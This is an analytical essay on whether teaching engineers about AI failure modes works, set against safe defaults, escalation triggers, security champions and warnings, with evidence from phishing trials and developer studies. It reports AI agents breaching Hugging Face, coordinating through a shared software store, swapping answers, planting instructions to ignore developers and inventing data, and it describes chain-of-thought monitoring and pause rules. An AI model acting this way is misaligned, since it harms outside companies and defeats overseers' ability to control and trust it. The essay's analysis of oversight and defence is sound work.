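The model a company selects for its engineers is also a default, and changing it may prevent more cheating than a course would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model cheats on 20% of a company's tasks and another on 2%, and that reviewers catch 30% of the cheating. Over 1,000 tasks, reviewers would miss about 140 cases from the first model. A course that raised their catch rate to 45% would reduce that to 110, while switching to the second model without a course would reduce it to 14.

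Switching models has less of an advantage over the course when the models' cheating rates are closer. If the first model cheated on only 2.5% of tasks, the course and the switch would each leave about 14 undetected cases.

A company would have to measure the real rates on its own work, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in normal use. A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model resists prompt injection.

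### Who still has to know the failure

The person who chooses the model has to know that models can cheat and check how often each candidate does. Kern also accepts that building safe tools takes deep expertise. Supporters of universal training can fairly reply that safe defaults still depend on someone having this knowledge. But safe defaults are valuable because fewer people need it, and it is much easier to make a dozen people expert than several thousand.

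However, product teams still have to make some decisions. A framework can force every request to pass an authorisation check, but *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* acknowledges that who may do what usually depends on the application. Similarly, a company's platform can start every new agent with no permissions, but somebody on the bug-report team has to decide which to grant. An engineer who has never heard of prompt injection might give the agent access to the configuration settings so that it can answer more questions. The platform would treat that as a deliberate and legitimate override.

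Google also decided to train engineers on the exceptions to its protections. The one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code was in "unsafe" Rust, which permits operations that the language cannot check and makes up about 4% of that code. A second protection, in the memory allocator, made the flaw impossible to exploit. According to Vander Stoep, Google then improved its crash reports, which had not clearly identified the problem, and began adding a module on unsafe code to its Rust training. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to train whoever can grant permissions or turn off a check. That could be a small fraction of the engineers at a large company with a central platform, but it is probably all of them at a five-person firm that connects a bought-in model to its own customer records.

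## The case for specialists and clear escalation rules

A company that trains only the people who can grant permissions or turn off a check already relies on a small group of experts. Supporters of specialists would have a similar group judge anything odd that happens later. Most engineers would learn a short list of warning signs and whom to call. They would escalate a warning sign by passing it to people with the authority to stop the activity. Deep training would go to the few who decide how to respond.

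For the team whose agent answers bug reports, the escalation list might have three entries: the agent opened something it had not been given access to, changed a test, or left a message for another agent. An engineer who sees one of these escalates it without working out whether the cause is prompt injection or specification gaming.

A one-day course for 1,000 engineers takes 8,000 hours. Briefing them on the list for 15 minutes instead would take 250 hours, leaving enough time for 20 specialists to train for more than nine weeks each.

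### Why a short course may not be enough

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising it can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves), so a one-day course is unlikely to enable a web programmer to do it alone.

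Experts can also make mistakes. In late June, OpenAI's on-call responders traced an alert to agents that were using a shared software store as a message board, and advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the security team's failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". His criticism counts against relying on specialists alone more than it counts against escalation rules, which are supposed to leave less to one person's judgement during an incident.

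OpenAI already had a way for employees to escalate a possible AI safety incident. Under the incident response plan described in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), staff would then rate the incident's severity and notify the right teams. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encouraged people to speak up "especially when they’re unsure". Even so, one team's observations in late May did not make the danger clear to the leaders who handled a related outage in July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that weak escalation contributed to the incident and promises clearer rules on when to escalate.

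### How OpenAI's escalation plan works

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan. The protocol consists of triggers, a route for warnings, named owners and decision rights.

The **triggers** are behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. OpenAI's examples are an agent trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents or runs without permission, and getting past another company's security controls. Triggers mainly help engineers recognise problems. An engineer can see that two agents are exchanging notes even without knowing why it matters. Triggers also make it easier to act, because the engineer can point to the rule instead of arguing that the behaviour is dangerous.

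The **escalation route** takes warnings from employees and automated monitors to people who can assess them. Some monitors check the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of cheating or sabotage, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. This gives staff more opportunity to act on the evidence while they can still change the outcome.

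Jeff Brown, another expert quoted by IANS, said the agents took under 13 hours to go from compromising one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters of them. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, staff can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. That may be fast enough for a complaint about a skipped safety test, but it is far too slow for a report about an agent that is still running.

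Naming **owners** means specifying which teams must join the response. This helps teams act, because four teams that receive the same warning may each assume another is dealing with it. It can also help them recognise the problem. If alignment researchers have to take part, the company is less likely to do what OpenAI did at first and treat misaligned behaviour as purely a security problem.

**Decision rights** establish who can pause or end the activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to outsiders and approve a restart. They improve action because the person who gets the call knows whether they can stop the run. Control over restarts also matters because stopping a run achieves little if somebody restarts it before anyone understands the problem. In July, the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

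OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false. A company that adopts this rule has to accept unnecessary pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 severe alerts are real and that responders can clear 60% of the false ones in time. If they never clear a real one by mistake, they will pause activity 46 times per 100 alerts, and 36 of those pauses will be unnecessary.

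OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, applies similar reasoning to whole training runs. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. The people who want to continue would then have to justify it, which is easier on an engineer with doubts than having to argue for stopping.

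People who decide to stop an AI system also need a working way to do it. In August OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company. By November it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The news site also reported that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This automatic stop is a safe default because nobody has to escalate anything.

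OpenAI added a separate procedure in September for deciding which incidents to make public. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Anyone who favors disclosure but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. An engineer who is overruled about stopping a live run needs a right to appeal more urgently, but the disclosure procedure does not cover that case.

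### What happened to the Preparedness team

While OpenAI was writing these rules, it was also reorganising some of the specialists it would depend on. Its Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Dent (2026) used the word "streamlining" in the headline, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

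OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, so the disagreement is largely about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

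It followed a larger reorganisation. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July OpenAI had merged safety with research under a new vice-president while its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

The change may have put expertise where it is more useful. The Next Web points out that people can end up filing warnings with a central team instead of acting on them, and that the team's members may not be the people closest to the models. A cybersecurity specialist who works alongside the engineers can look at an odd result the same afternoon.

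The change may also have weakened oversight. No single team now has a complete view of the risks, and the people who judge a risk work on the teams that build the product. The Hugging Face incident involved both security and alignment, and a failure like that could go unaddressed because its two owners each see only part of it.

Events so far don't show which reading is right. The central team still existed when the models attacked Hugging Face, so having one was not enough to prevent the attack. In early August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. That suggests OpenAI can still show restraint under the new arrangement, but it had not said who made the decision.

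The Next Web also argues that a named team used to own such decisions, but on paper the team never had the final say. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's August report still described the group and the committee in similar terms. The reorganisation therefore seems to have changed who analyses the risks more than who formally decides. This still matters because leaders will probably make worse decisions if they get weaker analysis.

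Reorganisations also make escalation rules go out of date. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the team, had moved to a narrower job by August. If an engineer's instructions name a person or post, somebody has to update them after every such move, or warnings may go to someone who no longer handles them.

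### A trained volunteer in every team

Some software companies take a middle course called security champions, in which one volunteer on each product team gets in-depth security training but stays in their ordinary job. Colleagues take their questions to the champion, who answers the routine ones and passes the hard ones to the specialists. A champion for AI failures could check an agent's permissions before launch and look at a suspicious test edit the same day.

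If the 1,000 engineers work in teams of eight, the company needs 125 champions. A one-day course for everyone would take 8,000 hours, which is enough time to give each champion eight days of training instead.

Champions could help their teams recognize failures, because they know both how models fail and what their own product normally does. They could also help teams act on those failures, since many people will mention something odd to a colleague at the next desk more readily than they will page a stranger. But champions still have full-time jobs, and the teams where nobody volunteers may be the ones that most need help. When a champion leaves, the team also loses most of its expertise in model failures.

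The evidence that champions work is thin. It consists mostly of industry surveys and companies' accounts of their own programmes. In the surveys, firms with more developed security programmes are more likely to have champions, but those firms probably also spend more on security and have managers who care about it, so the surveys can't isolate the champions' effect. No known trial has tested whether champions reduce AI incidents.

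### Signs that nobody put on the list

A list of triggers can only include signs that someone has thought of. OpenAI's three published examples closely match what its agents did before and during the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI warns, "Future incidents may not resemble this one."

Three weeks after publishing the plan, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, agents had used the software store to swap answers between separate training samples, which clearly matches the trigger for unauthorised coordination. Two others don't fit any of the three examples well. Fried and Sabin report that in one, a model put instructions to ignore developer messages into its own summaries of its work, and in the other, models in training tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. OpenAI's full list may well be longer, but an engineer who had only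 the published examples would have had no clear instruction to report either case.

A company can write a broader trigger, such as "the agent did something nobody asked for", which would cover both cases but also many harmless ones. IANS recommends setting thresholds for particular actions, such as unauthorised access, scanning a network or using credentials, and deciding in advance how to isolate the agent. People can apply these thresholds without knowing why the agent acted, but an agent that invents data doesn't cross any of them.

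People can also notice an event but escalate it through the wrong process. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes an incident that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about for weeks before it became public. It looked to OpenAI like a research finding, whereas the Hugging Face attack had harmed another company. How a company classifies an event can have legal consequences, because the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it.

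Automated monitors can catch some of what people miss. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But while reviewing the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved, so this result is weaker evidence of how well monitoring would catch a new kind of failure. A small firm that buys access to a model may not be able to read its full reasoning.

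When monitors miss a problem, specialists hear about it only if a non-specialist finds it odd enough to mention. Suppose engineers report 20 of every 100 serious problems they come across, and specialists judge 90% of those correctly, so the company catches 18. Perfect judgment by specialists would raise that to 20, while doubling the number of problems engineers report would raise it to 36, provided the extra reports didn't overwhelm the specialists.

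If a company relies on specialists, its other engineers still need some training. A short list of warning signs may be enough for them to recognize the signs on it, but to notice anything else, they need some idea of how an agent normally behaves and why a departure might matter. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that agents can use stray files to coordinate may mistake an agent's first note for clutter and delete it.

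## Does awareness training change what people do?

Phishing training is the best-measured case of teaching people to recognise a danger at work. Phishing emails pretend to come from someone the reader trusts, to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Many companies teach their staff to spot these emails, then test them with harmless fakes. The fakes cost almost nothing to send and every click is recorded, so researchers have been able to run large randomised trials on people doing their ordinary jobs.

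### The San Diego trial

In eight months of 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital used ten different emails and randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link was taken to a training page. One group got general tips, another got an interactive exercise with questions, and the other two got versions of these tailored to the email the person had just fallen for. In the control group, those who clicked saw only an error message with no information about phishing.

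Averaged over the ten emails, the control group clicked about 14% of the time and the trained groups about 12%. The exact gap was 1.7 percentage points. In a trial this large, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gap is small compared with the differences between one email and another:

| What the email was about | Clicked, no training | Clicked, average of the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
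| A suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| A problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| New building evacuation rules | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| A traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| A change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

An attacker often needs only one click. If 20 employees receive the same phishing email and each decides independently, cutting the average click rate from 14% to 12% lowers the chance that at least one clicks from about 95% to 92%.

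The averages may understate how much the training pages helped the people who read them, because only people who clicked saw one. Fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month, so most members of the trained groups had not been trained in the second month. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

But few people read the training pages. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% registered no time, although some browsers may have blocked the timer. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions. They completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so Ho and colleagues doubt that the completion rate was low because people had grown tired of the training.

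The hospital also required staff to take a security course every year, which they could not close after a few seconds. This course made no detectable difference either. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for more than a year. Almost everyone had taken the course at some point, however, so this comparison cannot distinguish a permanent benefit from no benefit. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, given how quickly people forget such courses in other studies.

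### Would a better lesson work?

The most hopeful result from San Diego is that people who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of falling for a later email than people in the same groups who hadn't finished one.

The hospital randomly assigned employees to an interactive exercise, but employees chose whether to finish it. Suppose careful people click on 8% of phishing emails and hurried people click on 10%, and that careful people finish the exercise while hurried people don't. Those who finished would then click 20% less often than those who didn't, even if the exercise taught them nothing.

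Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that the exercise taught something to the people who finished it. Those people had an advantage that people who finished a page of written tips did not. If the advantage existed only because careful people finish whatever they start, both groups should have had it. This argument is reasonable, but the exercise required an answer to every question, while someone could finish the written page by scrolling to a button at the bottom. Employees completed about 33% of the general written pages and 16% of the general exercises, so the people who finished the exercises may have been an unusually careful group. The researchers leave open whether the exercise itself caused the advantage.

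The whole-group results can't show whether finishing an exercise made people less likely to click. Both interactive groups and both written-page groups clicked about 12% of the time. But if a fifth of a group finished an exercise and became 19% less likely to click, the group's average would fall by only about half a percentage point.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial that came closer to testing what happens when people have to finish their training. It covered 12,511 employees at an American financial technology firm between December 2024 and April 2025. About half watched compulsory video lectures and took a quiz. Most of the rest did the same and then practised on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 received training after the trial. Within three months, each person received one fake phishing email.

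The untrained group clicked 9.8% of the time, the lecture group 10.6% and the group with exercises 10.4%. The three groups reported the email to the security team 8.9%, 9.5% and 9.9% of the time, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The control group was so small that the comparison between trained and untrained staff has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. The trial provides much stronger evidence about the exercises, because each of the two trained groups had about 6,000 people. The exercises probably added at most about a percentage point to the effect of the lectures.

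An earlier poster, Rozema and Davis's *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), covered about 4,000 people and found that interactive training raised phishing reporting by 37% compared with a control group. In the larger paper, the corresponding gain was about 11% and could have been due to chance.

One result in the larger paper did favour training. Trained staff seemed to do better than untrained staff on the hardest emails and worse on the easier ones. If that held for AI failures, it would matter a great deal, since subtle failures are the ones tools are likely to miss. But the pattern depends on 462 untrained people split across three levels of difficulty, and the researchers had predicted that interactive training would help most with easy emails. Researchers would have to replicate the result in a new trial before a company could rely on it.

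The wording of a training page may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 rounds of fake emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked in one round clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical knowledge. After adjusting for these, the study estimated that clicking and seeing the page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time.

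The increase nearly disappeared when the page explained how phishing plays on emotions and mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than pages that didn't, which matters for course design because a marked-up example is an obvious thing to include. However, the university did not randomly assign page designs to employees, so something else about those rounds may explain the difference.

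### Reminders, warnings and a report button

A trial that began in 2019 had already raised the possibility that training pages could do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails. Half the employees saw a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half typed in passwords or took other dangerous steps 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the untrained half.

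In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had caught a real attack, but this explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. The San Diego trial found a small benefit overall. Together, the two trials suggest that voluntary pages do little rather than reliably backfire.

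The same company also tested warnings alongside the page. A third of the employees saw a short warning above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a longer warning that listed the reasons, and a third saw none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group with short warnings 1,427 times and the group with long ones 1,289 times. The short warning cut clicks by 64%, and listing the reasons reduced them only slightly more.

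That result probably overstates how well warnings work. The company put them only on its own fake emails, so employees never saw them on harmless ones and had no chance to learn to ignore them. Warnings also require software that can detect when to show them. But the difference between the results for the warning and the training page is very large, and both were tested in the same trial with the same employees.

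In a second trial, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of phishing training makes it effective. They sent three fake phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over a few weeks. Some of those who fell for one saw a training page at once. Others got only an email the next morning saying that they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed again. A control group got no feedback.

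Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning email. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. The warning email did better than the page on the looser measure of clicking a link.

Lain and colleagues conclude that the training worked as a reminder and that its content added nothing, because falling for phishing is mostly a lapse of attention. Some of the 25 employees they interviewed had failed repeatedly and still found nothing new in the material. But the warning email also contained a threat of a consequence and went to the employee's manager, so the trial can't separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of not wanting to look bad. It also ended too soon to show whether either effect lasted.

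Sending the training the next morning, when people might have had more time, worked about as well as showing it immediately. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a fake did not improve behaviour.

Employees were more useful as a group. In the 15-month trial, the company added a button for reporting suspicious emails and announced it in the internal news. About a tenth of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes, and at least 30% within half an hour. Over 21,000 people had the button, about as many as in the workforce Kennedy wanted to turn into "20,000 sensors". Apart from the company's own fakes, they reported 7,191 emails, or about 16 a day. Nearly half were harmless, but software sorted the reports and left only about one or two a day for people to judge.

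This is better evidence for Kennedy's idea than the evidence he gave. It also suggests that a security team can cope with false alarms if software screens the reports first. Reports about AI agents would need similar screening, but "the agent edited a test and I can't tell why" is harder for software to sort than an email with a known malicious link.

### Why so many studies report success

Companies that sell training report much larger effects. KnowBe4, which supplied San Diego's annual course, says organisations in Africa can cut their staff's susceptibility to phishing by 79% in a year (Davison, 2026, *Security awareness training can curb phishing*). The company's worldwide report covers 42 million fake emails. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year and found that the rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

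Both figures describe a fall over time, which is weak evidence that training works unless it is compared with results from untrained people who received the same emails over the same period. A company that sent San Diego's vacation email in January and its Outlook email in December would see clicks drop by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Employees who are likely to click may also leave, and the rest may learn to recognise the style of the tests. KnowBe4's large sample doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

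Much of the older academic evidence has a different problem. Ho and colleagues explain that most of the early studies took place in laboratories, where volunteers played a role and had agreed to spend time on the material. In one study, volunteers trained for 15 minutes and got better at telling phishing from real email. But at San Diego, the median time on the written pages was 10 seconds or less.

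Some early studies took place in real organisations, but two of the best known had no untrained group for comparison. An early study that had one, a randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues published in 2014, found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff. A survey of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training, but those organisations probably also spend more on other ways of preventing incidents.

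*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training in general. It measured effects in standard deviations so that studies using different scales could be compared. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar predictors of behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. Behaviour itself improved by 0.36 standard deviations, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.80. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and trainers are now "extremely good" at changing what people know and think about security, but not at changing what they do.

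That claim is slightly too strong. A range that reaches 0.80 is consistent with a large effect on behaviour as well as none, so the combined studies mainly show how poorly researchers have measured behaviour. An earlier survey of 142 papers, *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, found gains in most of them, but many had small samples or did not test employees. The large workplace trials are more informative than either review and suggest an effect close to zero.

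A quiz at the end of a course on AI failures is a poor measure of whether the training will change engineers' behaviour. It is easy to run and will probably show a large improvement in what they know, but that improvement is little evidence that they will read changes to the tests when they are busy.

### How quickly the lesson fades

Even the knowledge people gain from training doesn't last. In the studies Ho and colleagues review, people score higher on security quizzes right after training, but four to five months later they score no better than they did before it. One study found that the benefit of a single session had disappeared after a month. Lain and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect of a phishing exercise lasted 10 to 30 days.

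If a course's benefit shrank steadily to nothing over five months and the company repeated the course once a year, staff would have, on average over the year, about a fifth of the first day's benefit. In the earlier invented example, that would cut incidents averted from 2.4 to about 0.5.

The obvious way to reduce forgetting is to hold shorter, more frequent sessions, and Lain's results suggest that a brief reminder might be enough. Engineers may also forget more slowly than office workers if they use what they learned. Someone who reviews an agent's code every day has many chances to practise checking edited tests. But practice helps most when people find out whether they were right, and a reviewer who approves a bad edit may not find out for months, if ever.

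### What safety training does for injuries

Workplace safety has a longer record of teaching people about hazards. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 22 randomised trials in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*. They found strong evidence that training improved workers' behaviour, such as their use of protective equipment, but not enough evidence that it reduced injuries, illness or symptoms.

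Injuries are rare, so it is hard to measure whether training prevents them. If 3% of workers are injured each year and training prevents a fifth of those injuries, a year-long trial would need more than 11,000 workers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The lack of evidence on injuries therefore doesn't mean that training fails to prevent them. But safer behaviour may not be enough to prevent injuries if many of them come from machinery and schedules that workers can't change. That would fit the advantage that Dyreborg and colleagues found for machine guards.

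Hands-on training seems to work better than lectures. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies of methods ranging from lectures and pamphlets to practising a procedure and getting feedback. The more active the training, the more workers learned and the more accidents and injuries fell. Most of the studies did not assign workers at random, so firms that paid for elaborate training may have been safer for other reasons too. *The Dread Factor* (Burke and other colleagues, 2011) found that active methods had a clear advantage for severe hazards and little or none for mild ones.

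Safety training appears to have changed behaviour more reliably than phishing training. One likely reason is that a worker who practises putting on a harness later repeats the same steps with the same equipment, while an employee who practises on one phishing email later gets a different one, designed to look genuine. AI failures fall somewhere in between. An agent that edits a test leaves much the same trace each time, so an engineer can rehearse finding it, but distribution shift looks different in every product.

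### From clicking to reviewing

A nurse who clicks on a phishing email is usually busy with something else and decides in seconds, while an engineer reviewing an agent's code is doing their main job, with technical skill and at least a few minutes. Lain and colleagues warn that their phishing results may not apply to specialised IT workers, such as the staff of a software company. In their 15-month trial, people who used computers all day for varied work reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails, about three times the rate of people who mostly used one program. They did not click significantly less than staff who rarely used a computer, so familiarity with computers may help people report phishing more than it keeps them from clicking.

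The phishing trials are most relevant to engineering work that resembles clicking a link. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and after the fiftieth request an engineer may approve one as quickly as a nurse clicks a phishing link. A course is unlikely to help much there. Code review resembles clicking less, but the resemblance grows as agents write more code and reviewers spend less time on each change. Choosing an agent's permissions before launch is slow and deliberate, so the trials provide almost no evidence about whether training would improve it.

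An effect as small as San Diego's may also matter more in code review than in phishing. A security team fails if one employee out of 20 clicks, but each flaw a reviewer catches is one fewer in the product, whatever the other reviewers miss. Catching two more bad changes in every hundred would be worthwhile. Trials with developers are a better guide to whether training can achieve that.

The result about warnings seems more likely to hold in engineering, where warnings may even be easier to apply. Software can only estimate whether an email is malicious, but it can detect with certainty that an agent changed an expected answer in a test file. A company could show the reviewer a one-sentence warning next to the change. Reviewers would probably start to ignore the warning if it also appeared on every harmless edit, so the company would have to limit it to the edits that matter most.

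Engineers, too, will probably leave training material unread if they can close it, especially when it interrupts work with a deadline. The fintech trial suggests that making the training compulsory is not enough. A company should therefore be wary of counting completed courses as protection, even if the courses are good.

Failure-mode training may change behavior more than phishing training did, mainly because engineers may know less to begin with. The Swiss company already trained its staff on phishing when they joined and every year after, and San Diego required its annual course throughout the trial. So these trials measured the effect of more training on people who had mostly heard the lesson before. An engineer who has never heard of prompt injection can learn something new from a first lesson, such as why an agent that reads strangers' bug reports shouldn't have access to passwords.

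## Do trained developers and AI users make fewer errors?

Researchers can test whether training helps developers by inspecting the programs the developers write. Few experiments have done this, and the one closest to teaching developers how AI models fail had only twelve participants.

### Twelve developers before and after training

In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (2026), Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues asked twelve developers to build the part of a web application that manages user accounts, including logins, password resets and administrators' roles. Six of the developers had more than five years of professional experience. All started from the same empty project and used the same version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each developer built one set of features without guidance, took security training, and then built a different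 set from a fresh copy of the project. Half the developers built the two sets in the opposite order.

The training combined a security lesson, a method for deciding which layer of the software a fix belongs in, and a template for writing prompts. The template required developers to tell the model what the code should do, which versions of the language and framework it would run on, and what it had to check, such as who is logged in and which records that person may see. Developers also had to use a checklist to state their security assumptions.

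Two of the researchers then read all 24 programs and rated each weakness they found. The weighted score in the last row counts a critical weakness as four points, a high one as three, a medium one as two and a low one as one.

| Weaknesses | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 | 5 | −79.2% |
| High | 80 | 54 | −32.5% |
| Medium | 38 | 33 | −13.2% |
| Low | 20 | 19 | −5.0% |
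| All | 162 | 111 | −31.5% |
| Weighted score | 432 | 267 | −38.2% |

Nine developers improved their weighted scores, two stayed the same and one got worse. Chance alone would rarely produce this pattern (p = 0.006). But two of the nine accounted for about half of the total fall, going from 17 and 12 weaknesses to two each, while another improved by a single point.

Even after training, the average program still had about five critical or high-severity weaknesses, down from almost nine.

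The training helped most with problems that a developer can describe in a prompt. Failures to check who may see or change something fell from 30 to 14, and weaknesses in logins, passwords and account recovery fell from 47 to 26. Weaknesses in handling sensitive data and encryption fell only from 16 to 15, and those that let attackers overload the system or guess passwords without limit rose from 13 to 15. Kharma and colleagues suggest that the last two kinds depend more on the framework's default settings and on deeper expertise. If so, safe defaults would help most with these weaknesses.

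### What else could explain the improvement

The study had no control group, and everyone did the untrained run first. By the second run, the developers had already built one account system with the same starter project and the same model. Swapping the two sets of features guards against one set being easier, but separating the effects of training and practice would have required some developers to do both runs without training. Kharma and colleagues doubt that practice explains the whole improvement, because it was large and most participants improved. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much twelve untrained developers would have improved on a second attempt.

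The study's first two authors did the grading. They worked independently from a written guide and then settled their disagreements, but the paper does not mention hiding from them which programs came from trained developers. A grader who knows this and hopes the training worked may unintentionally rate a borderline weakness as high instead of critical. This bias could most affect the 79% fall in critical weaknesses. The fall in the total count depends less on such judgements, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.037).

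Developers could have left fewer weaknesses in their code after training because they built fewer features. Kharma and colleagues tested the features only to confirm that they could grade each submission, and did not compare how much of the requested software worked before and after training. They describe their result as an association, not as proof that the training caused the improvement.

### A lesson or a checklist?

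The prompt template makes the result even harder to interpret. The developers got both a lesson and the template, so the study can't show how much each contributed. A lesson helps only if people remember it at the right moment, while a checklist, template or reminder tells them what to check as they work. The difference matters to a company because it could add a template to every coding agent's instructions in an afternoon without teaching anyone.

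Other research suggests that much of the effect came from the template. Kharma and colleagues cite a study by Khoury and colleagues in which ChatGPT often wrote insecure programs even though it could recognise and explain the flaws when asked. They also cite Tony and colleagues, who reduced security weaknesses in code from three older OpenAI models by changing the prompts. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the model, the software around it and the prompt across 360 runs of coding agents. Small changes to the prompt were the most effective remedy.

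But a developer using a template still has to know the answers to its questions, such as who may open each uploaded document, and notice when the model's code doesn't match them. All twelve developers had the same template, yet two removed almost every weakness and three made no progress on the weighted score. With so few people, some of that spread is probably luck, but what each developer wrote in the template very likely made a difference too.

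Developers can also behave much as ChatGPT did in Khoury's study. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, hired 80 freelance developers to write code that registers new users and stores their passwords, and randomly assigned 20 to each of four groups. One group got no special instruction, one was told to use an AI tool, one got a one-sentence instruction to store the passwords securely, and one got both instructions.

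Of the 20 developers without special instructions, 15 first submitted programs that stored passwords in plain text, where anyone who broke into the database could read them. The researchers then asked those 15 to make the storage secure. Fourteen submitted new programs that hashed the passwords, or scrambled them in a way that is hard to reverse, and 12 scored at least five out of seven for security. They had been taught nothing in between, so they either already knew how to do it or could find out during the task. Most had not thought to do it until asked.

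Overall, the one-sentence instruction significantly improved security, and it worked just as well for developers who had also been told to use AI. The researchers assigned the instruction at random, so the experiment supports reminders much more strongly than Kharma's study supports lessons. The freelancers did the work in the first half of 2024, and today's assistants might hash passwords without being asked, which would make the reminder less necessary for passwords. Developers could still overlook other risks.

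The instruction also specified which danger developers should think about. A company can give such an instruction only for a failure it already knows about. For example, it could add "explain every change to an expected answer" to the form that accompanies a code change.

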